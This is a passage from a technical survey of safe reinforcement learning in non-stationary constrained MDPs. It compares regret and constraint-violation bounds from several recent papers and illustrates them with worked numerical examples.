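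If B stays fixed while M grows eightfold, this total grows fourfold, so the average per episode halves. If the system drifts at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to M and the average stops shrinking. The algorithm restarts its estimates at regular intervals to discard old data. It requires B, or an upper limit on B, as an input. This version of the result also requires that some policy meets the constraint with a known margin in every episode. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) removes the requirement for B, but its bounds grow faster, as M^(7/8) or, with a further method, M^(3/4).

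Ding and Lavaei also let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones, which makes sense for balancing energy supply and demand but not for crashes. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues count only the violations and prove that both totals grow roughly as √T + C over T episodes. C is the sum, over all episodes, of how far the rewards and costs lie from the best fixed description of them. This bound suits temporary disturbances better than lasting drift. If a cost rises permanently by 0.1 halfway through 10,000 episodes, B is only 0.1 but C is 500, and C grows in proportion to the length of the run.

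Two results from 2025 allow constraints to change without any limit. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret and violation grow roughly as √K over K episodes, even though safe episodes do not offset violations in others. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the benchmark policy must be safe in every episode and is therefore easier to match. The method also assumes that the learner finds out after each episode what every possible action would have cost, which is rarely known in a plant.

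The method in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) needs only the costs of the actions taken. Under arbitrary change, however, it lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones and guarantees only a fraction ρ/(1+ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the margin by which the safest policy always meets the constraints. The guaranteed share is about 9% when ρ is 0.1 and can never exceed half.

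*Bandits in Flux* (2026) treats a simpler problem with no states, and its algorithm adapts to changing costs and constraints without advance knowledge of how much they will change. The method in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode with high probability. It allows the task losses to change, but requires fixed dynamics, a fixed cost distribution and a starting policy known to be safe.

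Their method mixes the known policy with a new one. Suppose the budget is 10, the known policy costs at most 8 and the new one might cost as much as 18. Using the new policy in 20% of episodes keeps the expected cost to at most 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 18 = 10. If ageing equipment raised the known policy's cost to 12, no mixture would be certain to meet the budget. The learner in these problems could at least observe the higher cost, but a controller that relies on an outdated detector might miss it.
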